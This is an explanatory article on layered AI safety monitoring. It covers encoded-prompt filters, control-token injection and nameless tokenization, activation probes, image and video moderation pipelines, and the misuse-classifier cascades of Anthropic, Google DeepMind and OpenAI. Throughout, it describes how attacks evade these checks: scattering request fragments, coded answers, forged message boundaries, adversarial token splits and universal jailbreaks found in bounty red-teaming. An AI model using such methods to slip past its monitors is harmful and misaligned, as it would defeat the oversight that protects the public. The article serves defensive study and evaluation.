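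About five-sixths of that collection was encoded, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to false alarms in real traffic. Zychlinski and Kainan give no separate false-positive rate, but it can be estimated from their other results. They also tested each encoding separately, using equal numbers of original and encoded prompts. Each tokenizer's accuracy was the same for four of the five encodings (99.6% for Qwen 3, for example). The most likely explanation is that the filter caught nearly every encoded prompt and wrongly flagged the same few ordinary prompts each time. If so, the false-positive rate is twice the error rate, or about 0.4% for Llama 3.2, 0.8% for Qwen 3 and GPT-4o, and 1.2% for Gemma 3. At those rates, a million ordinary English prompts would produce between 4,000 and 12,000 false alarms.

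Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the basic filter confuses them with encoded text. Zychlinski and Kainan recognise these scripts by adding the older GPT-2 tokenizer, which often splits a single Chinese or Arabic character into several tokens. Converting each token back to text separately produces at least one character per token, so the combined text is longer than the original message. For text in the Latin alphabet, the two lengths are equal. Comparing the lengths identifies the script, but they didn't test encoded Chinese or Arabic, so a message in these scripts still needs another check.

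They didn't test source code either. Code contains many symbols and abbreviated names, and it may include keys or file hashes that look just like encoded text. The operator of a coding assistant would need to measure false positives on its own traffic before using the filter.

A short encoded passage in a long ordinary message may barely change the average token length, so Zychlinski and Kainan apply the filter to a sliding window of, say, five tokens. They illustrate this with one message but give no error rate. The sliding window would probably cause more false alarms, because an unusual surname can also break into short tokens.

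The filter detects unusual text, which may be harmless, so it's better used to flag messages for closer checking than to refuse them. But the judge that does this checking must be able to read encoded messages, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that many guard models can't do this reliably.

### Keeping control tokens out of untrusted text

A chat model receives a whole conversation as one sequence of tokens, in which reserved control tokens mark where the operator's instructions end, where the user's message begins and where a tool returns a result. Each control token has a written form, which is public for open-weight models. A standard tokenizer converts this written form into the control token wherever it appears, even in a user's message or a retrieved web page. As a result, text that a filter processes as a few odd characters reaches the model as what looks like a genuine message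 boundary.

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, examined the tokenizers of 256 popular open-weight chat models and found that all of them do this. A setting meant to prevent it still left 56.6% of them exposed. The setting covers only tokens that the developer registered as special, and many developers hadn't registered the markers for tool calls and reasoning.

Standard tokenizers look up control tokens in a table before they split the rest of the text. In nameless tokenization, all message content goes through a copy of the tokenizer whose table is empty, so no string in a message can produce a control token. A separate step inserts control tokens by ID number where the conversation's template requires them.

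Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 variations of the written forms by changing case, spacing and Unicode characters. Without a defence, 27.3% of them placed a reserved token in the model's input, compared with 5.1% with the existing setting and 0.0% with nameless tokenization.

Filters that remove or replace the written forms also blocked every variation in this test, but they damage legitimate text about these tokens, such as technical documentation. Yang and colleagues measured the damage with 200 tasks in which a model had to copy, identify, count or edit the written forms. Models completed 59.9% of the tasks with nameless tokenization, 24.1% with the best of three such filters, and 2.2% when the filter deleted the written forms. Nameless tokenization barely changed accuracy on ordinary tasks (88.9%, compared with 89.1% without it).

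Nameless tokenization protects the structure of the model's input but doesn't filter its content, so a model can still follow text that merely resembles a message boundary. When the operator's instructions only described the task, imitating a new user message worked 99.9% of the time with standard tokenization and 92.8% with nameless tokenization. The benefit was larger when the operator had also told the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack's success rate then fell from 98.3% to 50.0%. But nameless tokenization made imitated operator instructions more effective, raising their average success rate from 46.9% to 68.0%.

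Guard models built from chat models may need the same protection, because they too receive untrusted text inside a template.

### Reading the same tokens as the protected model

If a guard model uses the protected model's tokenizer, both receive the same tokens for the same string. The streaming guard model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) receives each token of an answer as soon as the protected model produces it. This is simplest with a shared tokenizer, because otherwise the operator must convert the tokens back to text and tokenize it again. But a guard model that shares a tokenizer fits only one family of models and must be retrained for a new tokenizer.

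A monitor can also avoid reading the text a second time by using the protected model's internal activations. *PGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that scores risk from these activations in the same computation that produces the next token. Like the probes mentioned earlier, such a classifier always works from the same tokens as the model. But it needs access to the model's internals, and it depends on the model having represented the harm.

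A tokenizer normally splits a string in one standard way, but its list of tokens usually allows many others. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) showed that these other splits can make a monitor miss harmful prompts. They trained a probe on the activations of OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probe recognised all 63 harmful test prompts when the tokenizer split them normally, 60.3% when the splits were random, and 31.7% when a search had chosen splits that weakened the model's refusals. The model also refused less often, so the monitor and the model failed together. An attacker can choose the splits only by supplying token numbers directly, which an ordinary text interface doesn't allow.

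Wolf and colleagues tried to repair the weakness by training the model to respond to randomly split prompts as it had originally responded to the normal versions. With the two best training methods, the original probe recognised 92% and 98% of the harmful prompts under attack. Training on harmless prompts alone barely helped, and the probe recognised only 33%. The two best methods reduced accuracy somewhat on general benchmarks, but they also helped with misspelled text, which anyone can send through an ordinary interface. The original model gave unsafe answers to 19.5% of misspelled harmful prompts, compared with at most 1% for the models trained with these two methods, although their training had included no deliberate misspellings.

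## Image and video moderation that relies on text recognition and frame sampling

KidsNanny, a child-safety filter that Panchal and colleagues described in March 2026, uses optical character recognition (OCR) to give its text-only judge the words in an image. OCR also helps determine whether the judge runs.

### How KidsNanny handles an image

Every image first goes through two visual models. A classifier estimates how likely the image is to be safe, and an object detector lists any safety-relevant objects and their positions. In the second stage, an OCR engine extracts text from the full-resolution image. A language model with 7 billion parameters then reads the extracted text and the object labels, and gives a verdict with an explanation.

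An image skips the second stage only if the visual models find it clearly safe and the OCR module detects no text in it. Panchal and colleagues list OCR as part of the second stage, but the routing rule depends on whether an image contains text, so some form of text detection must run earlier, at least on images that look safe.

When a harmless photograph has a threatening caption, the visual models find nothing wrong with it, so the image reaches the language model only if the text recognition program detects the caption. If the program misses it, the pipeline approves the image without running the language model. A missed caption matters less when the picture itself looks suspicious, because the image then goes to the language model anyway.

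For images like this photograph, text detection is a selecting first stage and transcription is a converting one. Suppose the program detects 95% of harmful captions and transcribes 90% of those legibly, and the language model recognises 95% of the legible ones as harmful. The pipeline then catches about 81% of harmful captions, even though no step falls below 90%. Panchal and colleagues don't report a miss rate for text detection, so the real figure is unknown.

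### Results with and without the second stage

Panchal and colleagues tested KidsNanny on 1,054 images (683 unsafe and 371 safe) from the sexual-content category of UnsafeBench, a public benchmark. They ran the test once with only the visual models and once with the full pipeline. The error counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| | Visual models only | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
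| Accuracy | 80.27% | 81.40% |
| Recall | 89.02% | 89.31% |
| Unsafe images missed | 75 | 73 |
| Safe images wrongly flagged | 133 | 123 |
| Time per image | 11.7 ms | 120 ms |

The second stage made the process ten times slower and reduced the number of errors by 12. It should help most when an image's safety depends mainly on its text, so the team also picked out 44 such images. The full pipeline caught all 25 unsafe ones but also flagged 8 of the 19 safe ones. With only 25 unsafe images in the sample, the true recall could still be as low as about 86%.

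In another group of 257 images, which combined text with other visual content, the pipeline missed 15 of the 155 unsafe ones. The other 58 of its 73 misses were therefore on images outside both groups, where text played no part. The language model received only object labels for these images, so it couldn't recheck them. On this benchmark, then, the visual models limited recall much more than OCR did.

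The test probably provides little evidence about the routing rule. The average time over all 1,054 images was 120 milliseconds, about the same as for the two groups with text (115 and 122). If many images had skipped the second stage, the overall average should have been lower. In addition, the 11.7-millisecond figure comes from a run with OCR switched off, so it doesn't include the text detection that the shortcut requires.

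The developers evaluated their own proprietary system, which they acknowledge is a direct conflict of interest. They withheld the model names and training data, so others can't replicate the results. Some of the figures for a competing model, Google's ShieldGemma-2, also contradict each other. Its reported recall implies that it missed about 44 unsafe images in the full set but 93 in the subset of 257.

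### Replaying stored inputs to find the weak stage

Switching the second stage on and off shows what it adds, but not whether a caption was missed in detection, transcription or judgement. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (Jayaraman, 2026) used a more precise method on a phone app that reads prescriptions and has a similar structure to a moderation system. An OCR program reads a photograph of a prescription, and a confidence check rejects photographs that the program seems to have read badly. A small language model then lists the medications, and fixed rules remove any that the text doesn't support.

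In *frozen replay*, the experimenter stores each photograph with the text that the OCR program extracted from it. The experimenter then feeds the same stored text to different versions of the later stages, so any difference in the results must come from those stages. To test a different OCR program, the experimenter runs it on the stored photographs.

Jayaraman's earlier tests were misleading because they used different photographs for each OCR program. In those tests, the app found 46% of medications with an older program and 21% to 25% with a newer one. When Jayaraman ran both programs on the same stored photographs, the app found 3% with the older program and 8% with the newer one, a difference small enough to be chance. Jayaraman withdrew the claim that better OCR had lowered recall.

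The main test used 49 photographs of 15 invented prescriptions, some typed and some handwritten. Counting each medication once per photograph, there were 76 to find. The app found six. Jayaraman assigned each of the others to the first stage that lost it:

| Outcome | Typed | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence check rejected the photograph | 0 | 30 |
| Name missing from the OCR text | 3 | 13 |
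| Language model picked out the wrong text | 22 | 2 |
| Rules removed a correct name | 0 | 0 |
| Found | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 45 |

The same pipeline had a different weak stage for each kind of input. On typed prescriptions, the language model often listed a clinic name or a word such as "Cap." as a medication. A larger model raised recall on typed prescriptions from 19% to 90% but still found none of the handwritten medications.

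Assigning each loss to the first stage responsible can hide a second problem. The OCR text contained 14 of the 45 handwritten names, but only two of those 14 passed the confidence check. So of the 30 medications on rejected photographs, OCR had read 12, and the other 18 would have been lost even if the photographs had been accepted.

Most of the handwriting problem turned out to be a programming error. The app cut out each line of text with an upright rectangle, which on a sloping line contained mostly blank paper. Jayaraman corrected this, then replaced the language model with Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, which can process images as well as text. Finally, the new model also reread the prescription lines from the photograph. The results for the 45 handwritten medications were:

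| Version | Names in the text | Found with confidence check | Found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Cropping corrected | 34 | 1 | 2 |
| New model added | 34 | 12 | 24 |
| New model also rereads the lines | 42 | 20 | 41 |

Correcting the cropping more than doubled the number of readable names but barely changed the final result, because the old language model still picked out the wrong text. An engineer who looked only at the final result might have concluded that cropping didn't matter. Similarly, the larger text-only model had seemed useless on handwriting because it had received almost none that was readable.

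The study is small, with one writer and one phone, and Jayaraman chose the corrections after seeing how the app failed on these same photographs. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how well the app would read other prescriptions, but they are better evidence of where this pipeline lost information.

### What happens to low-confidence images

In the final version, the confidence check was the largest remaining source of misses. It rejected photographs containing 21 readable handwritten medications. Without it, recall over all 76 medications would have risen from 67% to 95%, and the app still wouldn't have listed any medication that wasn't on the prescription. Jayaraman kept the check to protect against garbled text.

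The check was also a poor test of readability. It averaged confidence over the whole page, so one badly read medication line hardly affected the score. Of 15 photographs in which the original OCR had found no prescription line, 11 passed. Jayaraman calculated that checking for at least one such line would have rejected none of the adequate photographs, whereas the confidence check rejected 22% of them. The sample is too small to show that this would work better in general.

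When the app rejects a photograph, it asks the user to take another, so the user knows that something went wrong. A moderation pipeline could send images with low OCR confidence to a person or a vision-language model. If it discarded the uncertain text and approved the image instead, the confidence check could itself cause the pipeline to miss harmful content.

### Letting the judge see the image

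A judge that can process the original image doesn't depend entirely on OCR, but it doesn't always read text better. In Jayaraman's test, rereading the prescription lines with the vision-language model cut the share of wrong characters from 15.9% to 10.1%. On KidsNanny's 44 text-dependent images, the two vision-language models did worse than the OCR pipeline. ShieldGemma-2 caught 21 of the 25 unsafe images, and LlavaGuard caught 14.

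Part of this difference may come from how the models received the text. Jayaraman's model read one cropped line at a time, while the two guard models received whole pictures. Panchal and colleagues cite research by Qu and colleagues, who found that vision-language models tend to focus on the people and objects in a picture and overlook words placed over it. A judge may therefore need both the picture and a separate transcription.

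Processing images also takes time. LlavaGuard took about 34 times as long per image as KidsNanny's full pipeline, and its overall accuracy was slightly lower (80.36%). On the phone, the version that reread lines took 61 seconds per photograph, including 42.5 seconds of rereading, while the original took about 12. The rereading version also needed about 1.9 gigabytes of memory, compared with 545 megabytes for the original.

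An operator can limit the cost by sending only doubtful images to the more expensive judge. This helps when OCR detects text but can't read it reliably. It doesn't help with the missed caption in the earlier example, because an image with no detected text isn't flagged as doubtful. To catch those cases, the operator would also have to send the judge a random sample of apparently safe images.

A judge with access to an image may still not use it properly. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested six systems in which several language-model agents discuss a medical case and agree on an answer. They ran the systems on 14,400 cases, some with images and some with only text, while a separate model checked each step for errors. In 16.63% of cases, an agent stated something the case material didn't support. On one set of radiology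 images, the rate was 36.14%.

These errors usually appeared in the first reading, and later agents often built on them instead of rechecking the source. In one pathology case, an agent chose the right answer but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp and described the image as a view of an operation. The other agents built on this description, and the group unanimously chose a wrong answer.

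The exact rates are uncertain because the model that checked for unsupported statements was only moderately reliable, with an F1 score of 0.743 against medical experts, and tended to flag more errors than the experts did. The agents were diagnosing patients, not moderating content, but their mistakes illustrate why a reviewer needs to check the original.

### Frames that the model never receives

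Video pipelines also lose information by skipping frames, because processing every frame takes a lot of compute. Many video-language models take a small number of evenly spaced frames, such as 16, whatever the length of the video. In a two-minute video at 30 frames a second, which has 3,600 frames, 16 samples that include the first and last frames are eight seconds apart. A four-second scene can fall entirely between two samples, so the model receives none of the 120 frames a viewer would see. With 32 frames from an hour-long video, the gaps are almost two minutes.

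In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) tested five open models on ordinary videos with a four-second harmful scene at a random point. The models' average omission rates ranged from 93% to 100%. Cao and colleagues were concerned about people who rely on automatic summaries, but they measured omissions by asking the models directly whether the video contained violence, crime or pornography. An open-ended summary could omit even more, because the request would not mention harm.

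Sparse sampling probably caused only part of the problem. In the two-minute example, a four-second scene at a random point has about an even chance of including a sampled frame. A model that recognised every harmful frame it received would miss only about half of such scenes. Even when harmful footage was visible in every frame, the models' average omission rates were between 71% and 100%.

Cao and colleagues attribute these misses to two later steps. The models compress each frame to save computation, which loses fine detail, and their language components then give too little weight to what remains. In one comparison, a model's image encoder alone recognised harmful videos more often than the full model did. A follow-up by Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, also traced some misses to compression after sampling.

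### Whether more frames help

Newer models have trouble with a different kind of video, in which each scene is harmless alone but the combination is harmful. In *Distributed Implicit Harm*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of such videos and asked models to identify the harm and explain it correctly. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 11.2% of the harmful videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 17.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 20.7%. Giving the models a written safety policy raised these figures to 14.5%, 44.3% and 38.3%. People who watched the full videos judged about 96% of the harmful ones to be harmful.

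Wang and colleagues then varied the number of frames for Gemini 3.1 Pro and two older models. Accuracy rose sharply up to 8 frames but changed by at most 1.7% from 8 to 64. Training the judge on similar videos helped much more. It raised the share of harmful videos detected by the strongest versions of the open model Qwen3.5 by over 60 percentage points, with no loss of accuracy on harmless ones. The judge was therefore the weaker stage on these videos, although the test doesn't cover brief scenes that fall between sampled frames.

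In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguished AI-generated clips that pass moderation because of frame sampling from those that pass even when every frame is scored. They built a pipeline that scores 8 of a clip's 97 frames and blocks the clip if any score exceeds a threshold. From the clips that passed, they took 107 that a model processing the frames in order had judged harmful. Scoring all 97 frames caught 35 of these, but in the other 72, no frame exceeded the threshold.

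More frames can't help with those 72, because the pipeline ignores the order of the frames. If $s(f_t)$ is the harm score of frame $t$, the score of clip $V$ is

$$b(V) = \max_t s(f_t)$$

Shuffling the frames doesn't change their maximum score, so this pipeline must approve both versions of a clip or block both, even when only the original order is harmful. People blocked 70.6% of the missed clips in the original order and 16.0% when the frames were shuffled. Those who saw only eight still frames from each clip blocked 59.8%, so the sample often contained enough evidence, but the pipeline lost it by scoring the frames separately.

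Cao and colleagues chose requests for harm that unfolds over time, so extra frames might fix a larger share of misses in ordinary videos. They also set the threshold using only 30 harmless clips. A detector that accounted for order could partly distinguish the missed clips from their shuffled versions, but they didn't measure how often it would flag harmless videos.

*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compared models' verdicts on 300 real TikTok videos with those of two human annotators. Gemini caught 34% of the harmful videos from text alone, 52% from sampled frames and 58% from the full video. Its flags were correct 49% of the time with text alone, 68% with frames and 59% with the full video. Qwen caught 24% with either frames or the full video, and its service rejected 14 of the full videos because the files were too large.

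Moving from text to images thus helped Gemini more than moving from sampled frames to the full video. A cascade can also limit the cost of checking video. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) tested this on AI-generated videos of 81 frames. Without a filter, viewers would have seen an average of 46.25 harmful frames per video. Checking every part of each video with a video-language model reduced this to 0.91. When a cheap guard chose which parts to check, 2.35 harmful frames remained, at about a fifteenth of the cost. With a budget large enough to check about half the frames, the guided version matched the full check. Harm that depended on the order of events was still the hardest to catch, and the cheaper version let through an average of 3.89 such frames.

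## Staged misuse classifiers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

AI companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but people keep finding ways around this training. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A *universal jailbreak* works on most questions in a dangerous field, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all run separate monitors to catch what gets past the training, and all three use a first stage that takes little compute, followed by a judge that takes more.

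Anthropic trains its monitors, called Constitutional Classifiers, on synthetic conversations written to fit a constitution, a list of permitted and prohibited content. The original version, from 2025, increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of real requests. Cunningham and colleagues developed its successor in three steps: a classifier that reads the whole conversation, then a cascade of two such classifiers, then a cascade whose first stage runs inside the protected model. They paid people to attack the system at each step.

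### Two classifiers with half the conversation each

The older design had an input classifier that read the user's prompt and an output classifier that read the model's answer. An attacker could split a harmful request into pieces and scatter them through a long, innocuous prompt. The input classifier would find no harmful passage, because the request existed only once the model had put the pieces together. An attacker could also have the model answer in coded language, which would look harmless to the output classifier because the key to the code was in the prompt.

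Both are interpretation mismatches, because the model and the user had the whole conversation while each classifier had only half of it. A more capable output classifier could decode some answers without the prompt, but not an answer whose code depended entirely on it.

Disguises like these also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but it scored 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that used such disguises. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces performance less.

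Their replacement, the *exchange classifier*, reads the prompt and then the answer, a batch of tokens at a time, as the model produces it. It always has the earlier conversation as context, and it can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic's engineers made it by letting the input classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, read the answer as well, which required no special training.

The old output classifier was a smaller model than the exchange classifier, so the exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair. If the exchange classifier catches more, the reason could be the added context, the larger model reading the answers, or both.

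### What the red-teaming counts can show

To compare the systems, Cunningham and colleagues offered red-teamers up to $35,000 to find one attack strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight of their questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. They classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

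| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the old system's, but the intervals overlap almost completely. If the two systems were equally hard to break, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time.

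The real uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate, because they were calculated as if vulnerabilities turned up independently. One red-teamer may send thousands of variations on a single idea, and two successful attacks may share a method. The old system also guarded a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the other two guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

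Anthropic also changed the rules for the two-stage test. Red-teamers received sample questions with their grading criteria, earned more for universal attacks and less for partial ones, and no longer used up credits by sending queries. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions. Better guidance should help attackers, which would make the cascade look weaker than it is. But red-teamers might send more careless queries when doing so uses no credits, which would lower the rate per query and make the cascade look stronger.

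The number of complete successes follows the same pattern as the rates. Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work by the red-teamers' own estimates. One attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours. No attack on the cascade in the bounty programme succeeded completely. However, Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks of the cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of complete successes in the programme therefore reflects the attackers and their tools as well as the cascade's strength.

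### A small classifier in front of a larger one

The two-stage cascade from the first section uses two exchange classifiers. The smaller one screens all traffic, which takes up about 77% of the cascade's compute, and escalates about 10% of traffic to the larger one, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The engineers set the smaller classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming.

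The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. The newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software would have cut compute threefold even if that classifier had read everything, so adding the small first-stage classifier cut it by a further factor of about 1.8.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the cascade's vulnerability rate as matching that of the exchange classifier. The two estimates are almost identical, but they are based on five vulnerabilities for the cascade and two for the exchange classifier. The data are compatible with a true rate for the cascade anywhere from about a sixth of the exchange classifier's to ten times as high, so they don't establish that adding a low-compute first stage preserved robustness.

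The test also doesn't show which stage failed. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for "the vast majority", so we don't know the maximum recall the small classifier allows the pipeline. The red-teamers attacked the whole pipeline, and each of the five successful attacks could have got past either classifier. Replaying those attacks through the larger classifier alone would settle this, because the first stage must have missed any that the larger one flags.

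### A probe inside the protected model

A cheaper first stage makes use of work that the protected model has already done. For every token the model processes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

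Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The total $z_t$ is the *logit*, which is positive when the probe's estimated probability of harm is above 0.5.

The probe needs very little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

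A single unusual token can produce a high logit by accident, so in training the probe's logits are averages over 16 consecutive tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

In live use, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight replaces this window, because it requires storing only one number.

Training raises another difficulty. The probe has to give a score at every token, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each position's contribution to the training error:

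$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s}}$$

A position with a logit of 2 counts about 148 times as much as one with a logit of −3. The probe can therefore score the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, even in an exchange that later becomes harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange carries a large weight, so training strongly discourages it. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them reduced it most.

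On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. That rate was lower than for the cascade's small classifier and slightly higher than for its large one, with all three set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection of ordinary chats. None of the red-teamers who produced the test exchanges had contributed training data. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

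### Why the probe's mistakes differ

Combining the probe with the large classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two external classifiers. To explain this, Cunningham and colleagues compared how each classifier ranked the same attacks by suspiciousness. The two external classifiers ranked them similarly, while the probe's ranking agreed less with the large classifier's, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data.

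A likely reason is that the probe starts from the protected model's own interpretation of the text, while an external classifier has to interpret the text independently. The protected model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can give a useful answer, and traces of that meaning may appear in its activations even when another model would miss it. Monitors that share a tokenizer with the protected model gain the same advantage. The rankings fit this explanation but don't prove it.

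In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe is thus both the first stage and part of the judge, which limits how much it helps that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. The classifier can supply missing evidence when the probe escalates an exchange with an inconclusive score, but not when the probe fails to escalate a harmful exchange. Cunningham and colleagues don't report the probe's recall at its escalation threshold, which would show how often it misses harmful exchanges.

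### Cost and refusals in real traffic

Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which the system records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries. The probe escalated 5.5%, so the second stage flagged about one in 110 of the exchanges it received.

| System | Cost relative to the old system | Refusals in real traffic |
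|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and eight times less than the earlier cascade. The earlier cascade's first stage used a third as much compute as the large classifier on every exchange, and the large classifier then ran on 10% of exchanges, for a total of 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The final system's probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of exchanges, so the total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43.

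The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. But their own version of the original design refused only 0.073%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the cascade it replaced, which refused 0.036%. The figures also come from different periods and models, and differences this small may reflect changes in what users were asking.

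Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and sent about 198,000 queries. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions. That is a rate of about 5 vulnerabilities per million queries, but the 95% interval of 0.1 to 28 is too wide to show that the final system is more robust than the earlier cascade. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old system. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in their favour about one time in 22. This is fairly good evidence that the newer designs are harder to break, but ranking them against each other is mostly guesswork.

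### Google DeepMind's cascade with two thresholds

The first section introduced the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built, which asks a language model only about prompts with uncertain probe scores. It monitors Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks, and its probe reads only the prompt, not the answer. The verdict on a prompt $S$ depends on the probe's score $f_p(S)$ and two thresholds:

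$$f(S) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f_p(S) \le \tau_1 \\ f_{LM}(S) & \text{if } \tau_1 < f_p(S) < \tau_2 \\ 1 & \text{if } f_p(S) \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

Here 0 means the prompt is cleared, 1 means it is flagged, and $f_{LM}(S)$ is the language model's classification. Moving the thresholds closer together saves money because fewer prompts reach the language model.

Anthropic's cascade sends an exchange to the second stage even when its probe score is very high. Google DeepMind's cascade flags such a prompt without a second check. False alarms at that score are therefore final, but the cascade can also catch attacks that the language model would have cleared, so its recall can be higher than if the language model read every prompt.

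Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error score than either alone, although the error bars were wide. The cascade used Flash on 8% of prompts. An even cheaper version, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt, also had a lower error score than Flash. The score gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the cascade catches more attacks. But they also report that the cascade missed fewer attacks than the language model while using it on less than 10% of prompts.

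### Prompts longer than the training data

Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Storing and moving the activations needed to train on long prompts raised training costs more than tenfold. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

The simplest probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, which dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose that a passage has 50 harmful tokens, which score 4 each, and that harmless tokens score −1 each. If the whole prompt is 100 tokens long, the average is 1.5, and the probe flags the prompt. If the prompt is 10,000 tokens long, the average is about −0.98, close to the −1 that a completely harmless prompt would score.

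In a cascade, this kind of mistake is worse than uncertainty. If the probe's score fell between the thresholds, the long prompt would go to a language model, which handles unfamiliar kinds of input better. Dilution instead pushes the score towards the harmless end, where the probe clears the prompt without a further check.

Some probes learn which tokens to give more weight, through a mechanism called attention. Kramár and colleagues found that these had the opposite problem and flagged too many harmless long prompts. Their alternative, MultiMax, takes the highest score instead of an average:

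$$f(S) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\; v_h^\top y_j$$

Each of the $H$ heads is a small detector with its own weights $v_h$, and $y_j$ is a processed version of the activations at token $j$. In the example above, a detector of this kind would score 4 on both prompts. The probe selected for the main comparison is a compromise. It takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, so a single odd token has less influence than it would if the probe took the maximum over single tokens.

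MultiMax was more accurate than the earlier designs on long prompts, even though its training data contained none. The best of the new probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes to monitor Gemini. Some unfamiliar inputs, including known jailbreaks and conversations with several turns, remained difficult despite the better designs, though training on more varied data helped with some of them. The new methods didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the probe.

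Anthropic's probe avoids dilution in a similar way, because it scores a moving window and can escalate at any point in the exchange. But Cunningham and colleagues compared probes only on exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens, so the comparison provides little evidence about very long sessions.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's first stage checks for a topic rather than signs of an attack. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the biological-risk monitor for an agent that can browse the web and run code. A fast classifier checks whether a message, tool call or answer is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines whether the content falls into a dangerous category and blocks it if so.

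Recognising a topic is easier than recognising bad intentions. A dangerous question made to sound like homework is still recognisably about biology, so a topic filter still sends it to the reasoning model, along with every biology student's questions. A filter that detects attacks, like Anthropic's, can screen out most of the students' questions, but it has to make a harder judgement with a smaller model.

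OpenAI tested the two stages separately:

| Stage | Test | Recall | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology or not, on material resembling real traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous or not, on difficult biology examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

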